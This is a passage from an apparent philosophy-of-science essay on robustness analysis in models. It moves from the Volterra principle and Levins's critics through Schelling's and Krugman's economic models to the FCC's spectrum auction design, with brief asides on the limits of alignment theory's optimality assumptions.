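The evidence since then is mostly favourable but hard to interpret. In California, an imported ladybird controlled the cottony cushion scale, a citrus pest, from the late 1880s. After growers began spraying DDT in the 1940s, the pest returned in large numbers. Farmers have seen similar outbreaks of spider mites and of planthoppers on rice. But in many of these cases, the spray killed the predators much more readily than the pests. Those cases show that pests multiply when their enemies die, which is less surprising than Volterra's claim that the prey gain even when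 a poison kills both species equally. The Adriatic figures are also hard to interpret because they are shares of the fish sold, not counts of fish in the sea. Sharks and rays breed slowly, so a threefold rise in four years may partly reflect changes in where the boats fished or what they kept.

### Three ways to vary a model

Volterra's equations are obviously false. In them, prey never run out of food, predators never get full, and either population can recover after falling to a thousandth of an animal. In *The Robust Volterra Principle*, Weisberg and Reisman (2008) tested the principle against such problems and distinguished three kinds of robustness.

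*Parameter robustness* means that a result survives when the numbers change but the equations stay the same. Modellers test for it by, for example, enlarging the board in Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregated neighbourhoods. For Volterra's equations, algebra shows that the poison lowers rb/m whatever the parameter values, provided it does not kill prey faster than they can breed.

*Structural robustness* means that a result survives changes to the equations themselves. For example, we can limit the prey's food by multiplying their growth rate by (1 − V/K), where K is the largest number of prey the environment can support. If K is 50, the equilibrium is 10 prey and 8 predators without the poison, and 14 prey and 5.2 predators with it, so the principle still holds. But the populations now settle at the equilibrium instead of cycling endlessly. This happens for any finite K, however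 large, so the endless cycles depended on the assumption that food never runs short.

Weisberg also considers predators that can each eat only a limited amount. He reports that the poison still raises the number of prey relative to predators. This result is weaker than the first model's, because the ratio can shift towards the prey while both populations shrink or both grow. In some models with such predators, a higher predator death rate raises the average number of predators, which ecologists call the hydra effect. The principle therefore seems safer when stated in terms of ratios, although Weisberg states his final theorem in terms of numbers.

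*Representational robustness* means that a result survives a change in the kind of mathematics. Differential equations treat a population as a smooth quantity. An individual-based model is a computer simulation that follows each animal as it is born, eats and dies, so the last predator can starve. Weisberg and Reisman built two such models, and the Volterra principle held in both. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) observe in *Robustness analysis* that this kind of agreement looks the most valuable, because the models have less in common, but is also the hardest to find.

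The agreement between models may be weaker evidence than it looks. Houkes and colleagues also report an argument that modellers were using the Volterra principle to calibrate the new technique of individual-based modelling. When an individual-based model did not show the principle, they replaced it with a more sophisticated one that did. If modellers keep only the simulations that give the expected answer, the agreement among those simulations is not evidence for that answer. Räz, in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, extends the mathematical results and argues that they amount to one general model, so there were never several independent models to agree.

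### From agreement to a robust theorem

Levins said little about how to get from a set of models to a robust theorem. Weisberg describes four steps, which modellers may carry out together or in a different order:

1. Examine a varied group of models and look for a result they share.
2. Find the structure the models have in common that produces the result.
3. Interpret the mathematics as a description of real things, for example by deciding what in a real orchard corresponds to the attack rate.
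4. Change the conditions further to find out what breaks the link between the structure and the result.

The second step is the hardest, especially when the models use different kinds of mathematics. Modellers can sometimes prove that the same mathematical structure produces the result in every model, but otherwise they have to rely on judgement. For the Volterra principle, the common structure is crosswise control in the equations, meaning that the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey. The theorem is that, under this condition and other things being equal, a general poison increases the prey and decreases the predators.

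This is an if-then claim, like the theorems about AI agents. To apply it to an orchard, a biologist must also show that ladybirds rather than, say, frost keep the pest's numbers down, and that nothing else overrides the effect.

### Orzack and Sober's objection

In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober published a critique of Levins's paper. They first disputed the trade-off between generality, realism and precision. According to *Strategies of model building in population genetics* (Plutynski 2006), they counted a model as more realistic if it includes more of the factors known to matter. If a modeller adds a term for crowding to an equation and allows its coefficient to be zero, the new equation covers every case the old one did and more, so it gains realism without losing generality.

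Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that zero is a special value in biology. Biologists have to look for crowding and measure it, and even a tiny amount can change how a population behaves. The vanishing cycles in the predator–prey equations support him. He added that a bad model can improve in all three respects at once, and that the conflict appears only when a model is already about as good as biologists can make it. Plutynski reads the trade-off as a practical limit on what biologists can do, which seems the most defensible version.

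Orzack and Sober's second objection matters more for anyone who wants to rely on agreement between models. They considered what a modeller might know about several models that all imply the same result.

The modeller might know that one of the models is true without knowing which. Perhaps a lake can support 40, 50 or 60 thousand fish, and three models that are otherwise correct each use a different one of these figures. If all three imply that the fish will survive the winter, their agreement proves this result, but only because one of the three models is true.

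Alternatively, the modeller might know that every model is false. A dozen models of a hammer and a feather falling to Earth might assume different drop heights and strengths of gravity, and in some gravity might weaken with altitude, but all of them leave out the air. All twelve imply that the hammer and feather land together, which is wrong, and adding more models without air would not correct the error.

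In the remaining case, the modeller doesn't know whether any of the models is true. The set might then be like the lake models or like the airless ones, and the modeller can't tell which from their agreement.

So agreement guarantees a true result only in the first case. But Weisberg notes that scientists use robustness analysis precisely because all their models are idealised, which puts them in the second case. Much alignment theory is in the same position. A theorist could prove that a result holds in a thousand decision processes, but if the agent behaves optimally in all of them, the proofs don't show what happens when it behaves suboptimally.

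### Levins's reply and Weisberg's

Levins accepted Orzack and Sober's logic but thought it missed his point. They count a model as false if any part of it is false, whereas most scientific models are partly true and partly false. Levins wanted to find out what follows from the true part.

Levins divided each model into a core, C, which all the models share, and a variable part, V, which differs from model to model. Suppose that C and V₁ together imply the result R, as do C and V₂, and so on. If the variable parts cover every possibility, then C implies R by itself. Usually they don't. A food shortage, for example, can slow population growth in endlessly many ways, and a modeller tries only a few. Levins thought that covering a wide range would still justify the claim that C *usually* implies R. He granted that this was not very exciting as mathematics but thought it might be good biology.

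The twelve models are wrong about the feather because the core they share leaves out air, which makes it false of the Earth. Finding that out takes observation, which Levins said comes in when biologists choose the core and again when they test what follows from it. His reply therefore defends the method by claiming less for it. Agreement among the models can show only that R follows from C, not that C is true. A further dispute, also found in economics, is whether models with a common core are independent enough for their agreement to mean much.

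Weisberg also concedes that Orzack and Sober's argument is valid for arbitrary sets of models. He says that robustness analysis finds robust theorems but does not confirm them. The confirmation, which he calls *low-level confirmation*, comes from earlier evidence that a kind of mathematics can represent a kind of thing. Suppose a biologist has watched a population for 20 generations and found that its growth slows as the standard equation describes. Predicting that this will continue is reasonable but risky, since a disease might arrive. It is much safer to say that *if* the population keeps growing this way, the equation will predict its size, because equations of this sort have represented populations well before. In Weisberg's view, the same kind of confidence allows ecologists to treat a mathematical link between crosswise control and the effect of a poison as a causal link between real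 animals.

Houkes and Vaesen, in *Robust!*, object that it is unclear how much this earlier evidence covers. It might show only that pairs of differential equations can describe populations, which is too general to support any particular pair. Or it might support Lotka and Volterra's equations specifically, but then those equations had most of their credibility before anyone compared the models. Either way, varying the models within a family cannot make the family more credible.

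Researchers have used Lotka-Volterra-type competition equations, which come from ecology, to describe how new technologies replace old ones, as ballpoints replaced fountain pens. In one set of simulations, strongly competing technologies disappeared at least as fast as new ones arrived, across a range of growth rates. If mobile phone models do disappear that quickly, competition might be the reason, but customers might also be copying each other, or the older phones might be wearing out. Trying more values in the competition equations could never rule out the other two explanations, because every version assumes that competition is what matters.

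The same worry applies to low-level confirmation in AI. Markov decision processes have an excellent record of describing problems that an engineer has specified, such as board games. That record supports using them to work out what an optimal player would do. It gives much less support to a claim about how a trained language model works, such as that it chooses its actions for their expected reward.

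### What agreement can still do

In 2025 McLoone, Orzack and Sober objected that a correct derivation is a logical truth, which a perfectly logical reasoner would already know, so learning of it should not change the probability of anything. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, replies that real modellers are not perfectly logical. Until somebody does the algebra, they don't know whether the Volterra principle depends on the assumption that prey cannot hide. If the principle still holds when prey can hide, they can rationally become more confident that the crosswise control is responsible for it.

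That seems right, but Lehtinen stresses that it establishes little. He calls the gain "non-empirical" because it concerns the link between an assumption and a result and adds no evidence that either occurs in nature. The gain is also tiny if nobody seriously suspected the assumption. A modeller learns almost nothing by replacing one harmless assumption with another, even a hundred times, so the useful tests are the ones that modellers think might fail.

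Agreement among models can also allow existing evidence for one result to support another. Lehtinen's example is climate modelling, where the same models produce past temperatures, which scientists can check, and future temperatures, which they can't. If several models show that both results depend on the same physical assumptions, getting past temperatures right supports those assumptions and, through them, the forecast. This works only if somebody has checked at least one of the results against observations.

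Houkes and colleagues report a general consensus that agreement between models is not, on its own, evidence that a result is true of the world. Agreement can show which assumptions a result does not need, which helps people apply it. For example, a grower worried about the Volterra principle can ignore that the simplest equations allow unlimited prey, but should find out whether the predators control the pest and whether they depend on it for food.

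### Why disagreement is often more informative

When models disagree, at least one of the differences between them must matter, and a modeller can look for it. For example, Volterra's equations, the simplest predator–prey model, produce endless cycles only if the prey have unlimited food. Records from fur traders show that numbers of Canadian lynx and snowshoe hares rose and fell roughly every ten years. Hares can run short of food, so an ecologist explaining these cycles needs something else to keep them going, such as a limit on how much each predator can eat or a delay before predators respond to a change in their prey.

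Houkes and colleagues describe another case, from models of scientific communities. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated groups of scientists choosing between two theories. He found that groups that shared all their results were more likely to settle on the worse theory, because a few unlucky early experiments could mislead everyone at once. Several models of a different type gave similar results. But when Borg and colleagues built a model in which scientists exchange arguments, they could not reproduce the finding. They traced the difference to assumptions that their model made and the earlier ones did not. The failure narrowed the kinds of research to which Zollman's result might apply, which another successful replication would not have done.

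Researchers can also produce a disagreement deliberately by removing the supposed cause. Lehtinen describes climate scientists running their models without the added carbon dioxide. These runs typically fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1°C, which is evidence that carbon dioxide produces the warming in the models and that natural causes alone cannot account for the observed warming. If the warming had still appeared, agreement among any number of models would have given no reason to attribute it to carbon dioxide.

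## Which false assumptions do harm? The debate in economics

Levins and his critics agreed that false assumptions were a problem and argued about how to cope with them. In an influential 1953 essay, "The Methodology of Positive Economics", the economist Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, and that false assumptions are no objection to a theory that predicts well.

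### Only predictions matter

Friedman's best-known example is the hypothesis that each leaf on a tree positions itself to get as much sunlight as it can, as if it knew the laws of optics and could move instantly to any free spot. Leaves can't do either, but the hypothesis correctly predicts that they are denser on the sunny side of the tree. Friedman thought that economists could likewise treat firms as if they calculated how to maximise profits. Few managers do the calculation, but firms whose decisions differ greatly from its answer tend to go bankrupt.

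The standard objection concerns predictions that nobody has checked yet. The philosopher Daniel Hausman compared Friedman to someone who test-drives a used car and refuses to look under the bonnet. She could ignore the engine if she could test the car in every condition it would ever face, but she has only one afternoon, so a worn belt is useful evidence of how the car will run next winter. Economists are usually in her position, because they want to know what a new tax or trade agreement will do. They have to rely on a theory in conditions where nobody has tested it, so they need some reason to think that whatever made it work before will still be present.

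Friedman's own career is a good example. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips showed that in almost a century of British data, wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Many economists in the 1960s concluded that governments could lower unemployment by accepting somewhat higher inflation. Friedman argued in a 1967 lecture that this would not work for long, because workers who came to expect inflation would demand higher wages to match. By 1975 the United States had unemployment of 8.5 per cent and inflation of about 9 per cent. In 1967 Friedman had a better assumption about what workers would learn. He could say that his theory simply predicted better, but it had not yet done so when he gave the lecture.

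Someone who has watched a language-model agent finish a thousand coding tasks is in a similar position if she wants to know what it will do when somebody tries to shut it down.

### Schelling's imaginary cities

If assumptions matter, economists need a way to learn from models whose assumptions are plainly false. A common example is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregated housing, which he published in 1971 and worked out partly by moving coins around a board.

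In a simple version, each square is either empty or holds a household from one of two groups. A household has up to eight neighbours, which are the households on the squares around it. It is content if at least a third of them belong to its own group. If it is not content, it moves to the nearest empty square where it would be content, and the moves continue until every household is content.

These preferences allow complete integration. Everyone is content if the two groups alternate like the colours of a chessboard. A household in the middle then shares its group with four of its eight neighbours, one on an edge with two of five, and one in a corner with one of three. Schelling then disturbed this pattern by removing some coins at random and putting a few back in random places.

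If a household has three neighbours of its own group out of eight and one of the three leaves, it is left with two out of seven, or 29 per cent, so it leaves too. Nearby members of its group then have one fewer neighbour like themselves, and some of them may now want to go. Its arrival elsewhere can also unsettle a contented household of the other group, whose share of like neighbours falls from two in six to two in seven. Moves become rare once households have gathered in clusters, where most have more neighbours of their own group than they need. In the version that comes with NetLogo, a teaching program for simulations, households want only 30 per cent of their neighbours to be like themselves but end up with about 70 per cent on average.

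Schelling measured nothing in any real city, yet many readers thought they had learned something about real cities. The economist Robert Sugden tried to explain why in his 2000 article "Credible Worlds". Someone who finds segregated housing in Detroit, Philadelphia and Baltimore will expect to find it in Cleveland. In Sugden's view, Schelling adds some imaginary cities to the list, and we understand completely how they work. We can generalise from them to real cities if they are credible, meaning similar enough to our world that they could have been real.

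*From Unrealistic Assumptions to Economic Explanations* describes this as a robustness argument, in which a result shared by several unrealistic models should also hold in a realistic model too complicated to analyse. Sugden took the argument to be inductive, while the paper argues that an improved version would be deductive. Any deductive version needs a premise that nothing the simple models omit would interfere with the result, which is the hard part to establish.

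Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009), in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, object that a model's similarity to the world is not enough to justify applying its results there. Schelling's checkerboard resembles a city in some respects but is very different in others, since people in a city live above one another in blocks of flats. A reader has to know whether such differences affect the result. Schelling claimed, without proving it, that the shape of the grid and the starting arrangement did not matter, and later work partly confirmed this. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen suspect that the model would never have become so famous if its result had depended on these details, though they admit that this is speculation.

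They find the same thing in another of Sugden's examples, George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. Suppose half the cars for sale are worth $10,000 to a buyer and half are worth $4,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will pay about $7,000, the average value. Owners who want at least $8,000 for a good car withdraw, and only bad cars are left. Akerlof sorted cars into good and bad, new and old. Readers accept this simplification because they can see that a continuous scale of quality would not change the consequences much, which is an informal robustness check.

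A model can also be credible without being true. Schelling showed that mild preferences can be enough to segregate a city. But in many American cities, officials and banks deliberately kept Black families out of white districts. Lehtinen points out that this kind of planning could explain segregation on its own, so deriving segregation without it does not show that it played no part. Finding out what caused segregation in a particular city, such as Detroit, requires evidence from that city.

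### Results that come from the mathematics

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright made a more general complaint in a 2006 essay on the "vanity of rigour" in economics. Economists have few general principles, and it is hard to derive much from the principle that people pursue their own interests, so they add assumptions until the mathematics gives an answer. They might assume that everyone lives for two periods, or that tastes follow a particular formula. Cartwright objected mainly to these assumptions rather than to Galilean ones, which only remove disturbances, because the conclusion may depend on the added structure. She also complained that economists vary these assumptions least, although they most need varying.

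The history of Harold Hotelling's 1929 model shows what can go wrong. In the model, two shops choose where to set up on a street and what to charge. Customers dislike walking, and Hotelling assumed that this dislike grows in proportion to the distance. A shop that moves towards its rival gains customers from the stretch between them, but also makes price competition fiercer. Hotelling concluded that both shops would end up near the middle, and thought this helped explain why competing products and political parties are so alike.

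In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont, Jean Jaskold Gabszewicz and Jacques-François Thisse showed that when the shops are close together, no prices are stable, because each shop can gain by undercutting the other. They corrected this mistake in the model by making the inconvenience of walking grow with the square of the distance rather than with the distance itself. Stable prices then exist wherever the shops are, but the shops move to opposite ends of the street. Hardly anyone has a firm opinion about which assumption about walking is right, yet the choice between them reverses the model's conclusion about where the shops will go.

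### Goods that melt

Kuorikoski and colleagues think that robustness analysis is the remedy for this problem and that economists do more of it than Cartwright acknowledges. They note that economics journals seldom take a complaint about unrealistic assumptions seriously unless the critic supplies a formal model showing that a different assumption changes the result.

Their main example is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry gathers in one place. It has two identical regions. Farm workers are split equally between them and cannot move, while factory workers can. Each factory makes its own variety of product, at a unit cost that falls as it makes more, and consumers like variety.

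When a firm moves to a region, its workers spend their wages there. The larger market attracts other firms, which save on shipping by being near most of their customers. It also attracts workers, who find more varieties of goods and lower living costs. But firms in the crowded region compete harder with one another, and half the farmers still live in the other region. Krugman found that industry concentrates when firms gain a lot from large-scale production, have considerable power over their prices and can ship goods cheaply. Cheap shipping lets a firm supply the distant farmers without locating near them.

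Krugman needed shipping to cost something, but modelling a transport industry would have meant adding its wages, prices and firms. He instead borrowed Paul Samuelson's assumption that a fixed share of every shipment melts on the way, like an iceberg. If a fifth melts, a factory that wants 100 radios to arrive must send 125. This implies that if radios double in price, the cost of shipping one doubles too, even though a real lorry and driver would cost the same as before.

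So one line of the model combines a substantial assumption, that goods are costly to ship, with a tractability assumption, that they melt. In 2002 Gianmarco Ottaviano, Takatoshi Tabuchi and Thisse replaced the melting with a linear transport cost and used a different formula for consumers' tastes. In their version, unlike Krugman's, the prices firms charge depend on where the other firms and the customers are. The main conclusions held in this version, and also in models where factories employ both skilled and unskilled workers. Kuorikoski and colleagues take this as a reason to think that the result comes from shipping costs, large-scale production and the mix of mobile and immobile workers.

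Other results of Krugman's model did not hold in later work. In his model, a tiny fall in shipping costs can move all the industry into one region, and a temporary shock can leave it there permanently. Diego Puga found that the shift becomes gradual if the growing region suffers from congestion or if firms differ. In the model by Ottaviano and his co-authors, the shift is still sudden, but temporary shocks no longer have permanent effects.

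Krugman also assumed that shipping food costs nothing. When Ottaviano and Thisse added a cost for shipping food, industry could stay spread out even where manufactured goods were cheap to ship, because food became expensive in the industrial region. Kuorikoski and colleagues do not count this against the original mechanism, because free food transport is a Galilean assumption and dropping it revealed another cause that works in the opposite direction. But anyone who applies the model to a country needs to know what shipping food costs there.

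### How much is agreement worth?

Kuorikoski and colleagues support their view with an analogy to measurement. If several thermometers of different makes agree, they are probably right, because they are unlikely to all fail in the same way. Probability theory shows how much this inference depends on the thermometers being of different makes.

Suppose an economist thinks it as likely as not that cheaper shipping concentrates industry in the real world, so she starts with a belief of 0.5. She expects a model to yield this result with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. After one model yields it, her belief should be

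0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67.

If three independent models give the same result, an economist can multiply the probabilities. If all three assume that goods melt in transit, and that assumption produces the result, the second and third were bound to agree with the first and she learns nothing from them. She may not know which case applies.

| What she has seen | Probability if the result is true | Probability if it is false | Her belief afterwards |
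| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model yields the result | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Three independent models yield it | 0.512 | 0.064 | 0.89 |
| Three models with the same flaw yield it | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Three models yield it, with an even chance that they share the flaw | 0.656 | 0.232 | 0.74 |

The last row is probably the most realistic. An even chance of a shared flaw removes about two thirds of the benefit of the extra models.

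These probabilities express the modeller's uncertainty before anyone has done the derivation. Kuorikoski and colleagues count two tractability assumptions as independent if the modeller has no reason to think that if one causes an error, the other will cause the same kind of error. On their view, melting goods and linear costs are independent because they distort the model differently.

### Discovery or confirmation?

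In *Buyer beware*, Alexandrova and Odenbaugh (2011) argue that philosophers have greatly exaggerated the power of robustness analysis. In their view, it helps discover hypotheses but doesn't confirm them. Alexandrova had earlier studied how economists used game theory to design radio spectrum auctions. She and Odenbaugh think a model only supplies a template, such as "in some situations, cheaper shipping causes industry to concentrate", without specifying the situations. Somebody has to fill those in for a particular country and test the completed claim.

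One objection from Alexandrova and Odenbaugh is that modellers never check all their false assumptions. Henry Horn modelled a forest as a set of trees in which each dead tree is replaced by another, with probabilities that depend on the species. He checked that it did not matter whether dead trees were replaced immediately, but he did not check his other false assumptions. Alexandrova and Odenbaugh say that a model can't identify a causal mechanism while such assumptions remain.

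Their other objection is that models are rarely independent. Economists trained in the same methods use the same tools, and they may choose false assumptions because those assumptions lead to the theorem they expect. In terms of the table, economists think their case belongs in the second row when it belongs in the third.

In *Robustness Analysis Disclaimer* (2012), Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni replied to the first objection that no model is free of false assumptions, so if one were enough to disqualify a model, no model could represent a cause. By the same standard, a physicist who used a slightly wrong value for the gravitational constant would not be representing gravity at all. This seems a good answer to the demand for perfection, but it doesn't show that the assumptions still left in Horn's model are as harmless as a small error in a constant. Kuorikoski and colleagues accept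 that checking one assumption was not enough to make his conclusions believable.

They also concede part of the second objection. If everyone in a field relies on assumptions that nobody questions, robustness analysis won't help. But they don't think economics is in that state, because economists can build a reputation by showing that a rival's result is fragile. They would "wager" that this incentive outweighs the bias towards confirming famous theorems. That is a guess about how economists behave, and neither side offers data on it. They take no position on whether Krugman's result is true of real regions.

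According to the reply, some theorems are valuable because their conclusions are false of the world. The first theorem of welfare economics is roughly that markets are efficient if everyone has complete information, nobody's actions harm or benefit bystanders, and there are no public goods such as lighthouses. Real markets violate all of these conditions. The economist Frank Hahn, who helped develop the theory, took the theorem as a reason to think real markets are inefficient, and economists use its conditions as a list of possible causes.

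### Assumptions that come in bundles

Robustness analysis requires modellers to change one assumption while keeping the rest, which is often impossible. The philosopher Chiara Lisciandra has argued, using cases from ecology and geographical economics, that simplifying assumptions are often so closely tied to the mathematics that changing one changes the structure of the whole model.

Ottaviano and his co-authors changed both the transport costs and the formula for tastes in Krugman's model, and the new formula altered how prices respond to competition. Krugman's result still held, so it does not depend on his particular combination of assumptions. But it could depend on one simplifying assumption in his model and a different one in theirs. If the result had failed, any of these changes could have been the cause. Larger changes leave the models with fewer flaws in common, but they make it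 harder to trace what caused a difference in results.

Optimality may be an assumption of this kind in alignment theory, because a theorist who replaces "optimal" with "fairly good" usually needs a new proof and perhaps a new definition of what the agent is doing.

### Can models be independent at all?

Alexandrova and Odenbaugh said that models are rarely independent in practice. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that they cannot be independent in the way the calculation needs. She compares models with bathroom scales. If several scales from different manufacturers all read 300 pounds when she steps on them, the best explanation is that she weighs 300 pounds, because her weight causes the readings. Nothing similar connects Krugman's equations to real factories, because what the equations imply does not depend on what the factories do.

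Models with a common core also fail the test of independence directly. Suppose the economist already knows that cheap shipping concentrates industry, and then learns that one model with shipping costs and large-scale production implies this. She should become more confident that a second model with the same ingredients implies it too. If the models were independent, learning the first result would not change her confidence in the second.

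The effect on the calculation can be large. Suppose that once the first model has produced the result, she expects the second to agree with probability 0.95 if the result is true and 0.9 if it is false. Agreement then raises her belief only from 0.67 to 0.68, whereas agreement from an independent second model would raise it to 0.80.

Harris also tries a more promising version, in which the economist is testing whether the core causes the result in the real world. Someone who already knew that the core causes the result would learn less about the second model from the first. But they would still learn something, because most models share tractability assumptions as well as a core. Harris thinks that even models that share no such assumptions can fail the test. If at most one of two formulas can be adequate, success with one is a reason to doubt the other.

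*Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts that Harris is right about the independence condition and that agreement does not establish that a result is true. Harris says that deriving a result from the core once makes it more likely that the core will yield it again. The paper replies that this is just what growing confidence in the core looks like, so a modeller can gain from robustness without independence. If a modeller suspected that the melting might be responsible for a result and then derived the result without it, she has ruled it out.

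The gain may be small. According to the paper, high confidence requires every assumption in the family of models to be either true or demonstrably irrelevant to the result, and few models in economics come close to meeting that standard. Alexandrova and Odenbaugh set a similar standard in 2011, but they applied it to any confirmation at all.

Another defence, by the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, treats robustness as the elimination of rival explanations. When Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water in 1827, one possible explanation was that pollen is alive. Grains of inorganic material jiggled too, which ruled this out and strengthened the later explanation that molecules were colliding with the grains. Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that this account fits experiments but fails for many models, and illustrates the difficulty with two rooms of murder witnesses.

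Suppose exactly one of three people saw a murder, and the other two are guessing among five equally likely suspects. If all three name the same man, the probability that he is guilty rises from 0.20 to 0.47 after the first answer, 0.73 after the second and 1 after the third. Agreement can therefore be powerful evidence even when most of the people giving it know nothing, but the investigator has to know that one of them is a witness. This corresponds to the rare case, described by Orzack and Sober, in which one of the models is right.

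In the other room, either everybody saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all promised to give the same answer. The first answer may be informative, but the rest add nothing. Economists whose models share a flaw are like the witnesses in this room. Harris argues that Schupbach's account does not apply in either room, or when the investigator doesn't know which room it is. Harris doesn't dispute that agreement is good evidence in the first room, but she denies that his account can explain why.

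### Where the dispute stands

The two sides are closer than they were in 2011. Defenders now claim less, and Lehtinen calls the gain from robustness alone non-empirical, but the sides still disagree about how much of the original claim holds. Fuller and Schulz (2021), in *Idealizations and Partitions*, argue against Alexandrova and Odenbaugh that robustness analysis can confirm hypotheses. Landes and Casini conclude that even very simple models can confirm a hypothesis in some circumstances. Lehtinen rejects their suggestion that confirmation is possible without varying the assumptions, because repeating a derivation, unlike repeating an experiment, gives no new information. Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a matchmade in heaven?*, returns to Levins's original worry about which assumptions a result depends on.

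Economists have since tested Krugman's mechanism against historical events. When Germany was divided after the Second World War, West German cities near the new border lost many of their nearby markets. In 2008 Stephen Redding and Daniel Sturm reported that these cities then grew markedly more slowly than other West German cities, as the model predicts. In 2002 Donald Davis and David Weinstein reported that Japanese cities bombed in the war, including Hiroshima and Nagasaki, mostly returned to their earlier relative size within a couple of decades. That counts against the idea that a temporary shock can move industry permanently, one of the features that disappeared when economists changed the mathematics.

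The robust part of the model therefore matched the data better than the fragile part. This is only one case, and Hiroshima may have recovered because its harbour and river were still there. But economists could not have learned from the models alone how much losing a market harms a city, or how quickly a destroyed city recovers.

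## How did auction theory get from theorems to working auctions?

Because governments have asked them to design real auctions, auction theorists have been able to build what they study and watch what happens, which Krugman could not do with his two regions. The best-documented case began in August 1993, when a new law allowed the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephones, to auction licences to use radio frequencies. The FCC had about a year to hold its first sale.

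The Federal Communications Commission had never run an auction. It used to hold hearings to decide which applicant most deserved a licence, and these could take years. In the 1980s it switched to lotteries for cellular licences and received nearly 400,000 applications, according to *The Greatest Auction in History* by McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie. Many winners were speculators who resold their licences. Congress now wanted efficient use of the spectrum, which economists took to mean that each licence should go to whoever valued it most.

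### What theorists could prove

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey analysed a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. He showed that a bidder can do no better than bid what the item is worth to it. Suppose a licence is worth $10 million to a company. If the best rival bid is $8 million, bidding $10 million wins the licence for $8 million, and any other winning bid would lead to the same price. If the best rival bid is $12 million, the company could win only by paying more than the licence is worth to it. So each company should bid its true value, and the licence goes to the company that values it most.

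Under certain assumptions, a seller earns the same on average whether the winner pays its own bid or, as under Vickrey's rule, the second-highest bid. Economists call this revenue equivalence. Suppose two companies each have a private value equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $90 million. Under Vickrey's rule, the price is the lower of the two values, which averages $30 million. If the winner pays its own bid, each company does best by bidding half its value. The higher value averages $60 million, so the seller again gets $30 million on average. The proof assumes, among other things, that the companies' values are independent and that the companies don't mind risk.

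The value of a licence is partly the same for every company, though, because it depends on how many people will buy mobile phones, which they all have to guess. Suppose a licence will earn any owner $100 million, and three companies estimate this at $80 million, $100 million and $120 million. If each bids its estimate and the winner pays its bid, the most optimistic company wins the licence and loses $20 million. This is the winner's curse, and sensible bidders allow for it by bidding less. In 1982 Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber proved that, in a model with values of this kind, an open ascending auction raises at least as much on average as a sealed-bid one. Bidders in an open auction can see how high their rivals are willing to go, so they have less reason to be cautious.

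Brock points out in *Sophisticated Economics for Complex Regulatory Reform* that these results mostly concern the sale of a single item. The FCC had thousands of licences to sell, covering 51 large trading areas and 492 smaller ones within them. Two licences for San Francisco are substitutes, since a company with one has less use for the other. Licences for Chicago and Minneapolis can be complements, because a company can serve travelling customers better if it owns both. The models also assumed perfectly rational bidders with unlimited budgets. According to Alexandrova and Northcott in *Progress in Economics*, theorists could not replace these assumptions with more realistic ones and derive the results again, because hardly any models of many-item auctions existed. Economists were later able to do this for Krugman's model.

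### New Zealand applies a theorem

New Zealand had already shown what could go wrong when it sold a set of nearly identical television licences in 1990. On the advice of consultants, it held simultaneous but separate auctions for each licence under Vickrey's rule. Vickrey's advice to bid your value is little help to a company that wants just one of the seven licences on sale. If the company bids on all of them, it may win too many, and if it bids on only one, it may lose to a richer company.

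Milgrom (2004) reports in *Putting Auction Theory to Work* that the Totalisator Agency Board, a betting agency, bid NZ$401,000 for each of six licences and won one, for NZ$100,000. Another bidder paid NZ$200,000 for a similar licence. Sky Network Television paid NZ$401,000 for each of four more, after bidding over NZ$2 million for three of them. Elsewhere in the sales, a company that had bid NZ$7 million paid the second-highest bid, NZ$5,000, because the government had set no minimum price. The consultants had forecast revenue of NZ$250 million, but the government received NZ$36 million.

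Vickrey's proof was correct, but it assumes that each bidder knows what a licence is worth to it. A bidder can't know this if the value depends on which other licences it wins. Revenue was low for the simpler reason that there was only one serious bidder, and no theorem guarantees a good price in that case.

### Designing the American auction

In Washington, telephone companies hired game theorists to argue for their preferred rules, and the FCC hired another, John McMillan, to help it judge the proposals. Most of the economists at first favoured selling the licences one after another. McAfee and colleagues use an example to explain the difficulty with this, which economists call the exposure problem. Suppose two licences are worth $1 million each to a company separately and $3 million as a pair. If the company expects to get the second for $1 million, it can afford to pay $2 million for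 the first. But if a rival then pushes the price of the second to just under $2 million, the company should still buy it, because the second licence is worth $2 million to a company that already owns the first. It ends up paying almost $4 million for a pair worth $3 million.

Milgrom and Robert Wilson, and separately Preston McAfee, proposed selling all the licences at once, in rounds. In each round companies bid on any licences they like. The FCC then announces the highest bid on each, and bids in the next round must beat it by a set percentage. A company that is outbid on one San Francisco licence can switch to the other if it is cheaper. This reduces the guesswork, but a company that wants a pair of licences can still end up with only one.

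The format gave every company a reason to wait and see what the others were willing to pay, and if they all waited there would be no bids. Milgrom and Wilson addressed this with an activity rule, under which a company that does not bid now loses the right to bid later. In the first auctions, a company that hoped to buy 12 licences had to be active on about 4 of them in the opening phase, 8 in the next and all 12 in the last.

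Theorists could not settle every question. Open bidding eases the winner's curse but also helps companies collude, and theorists could not show which effect would be larger. Some economists wanted to let companies make all-or-nothing bids for packages of licences, which would solve the exposure problem. But suppose one company offers $10 million for a pair of licences, and two local companies each value a different one of the two at $6 million. The local companies ought to win, but each would like the other to pay most of the $10 million, so they may bid too little and lose. The FCC chose open bidding and ruled out package bids.

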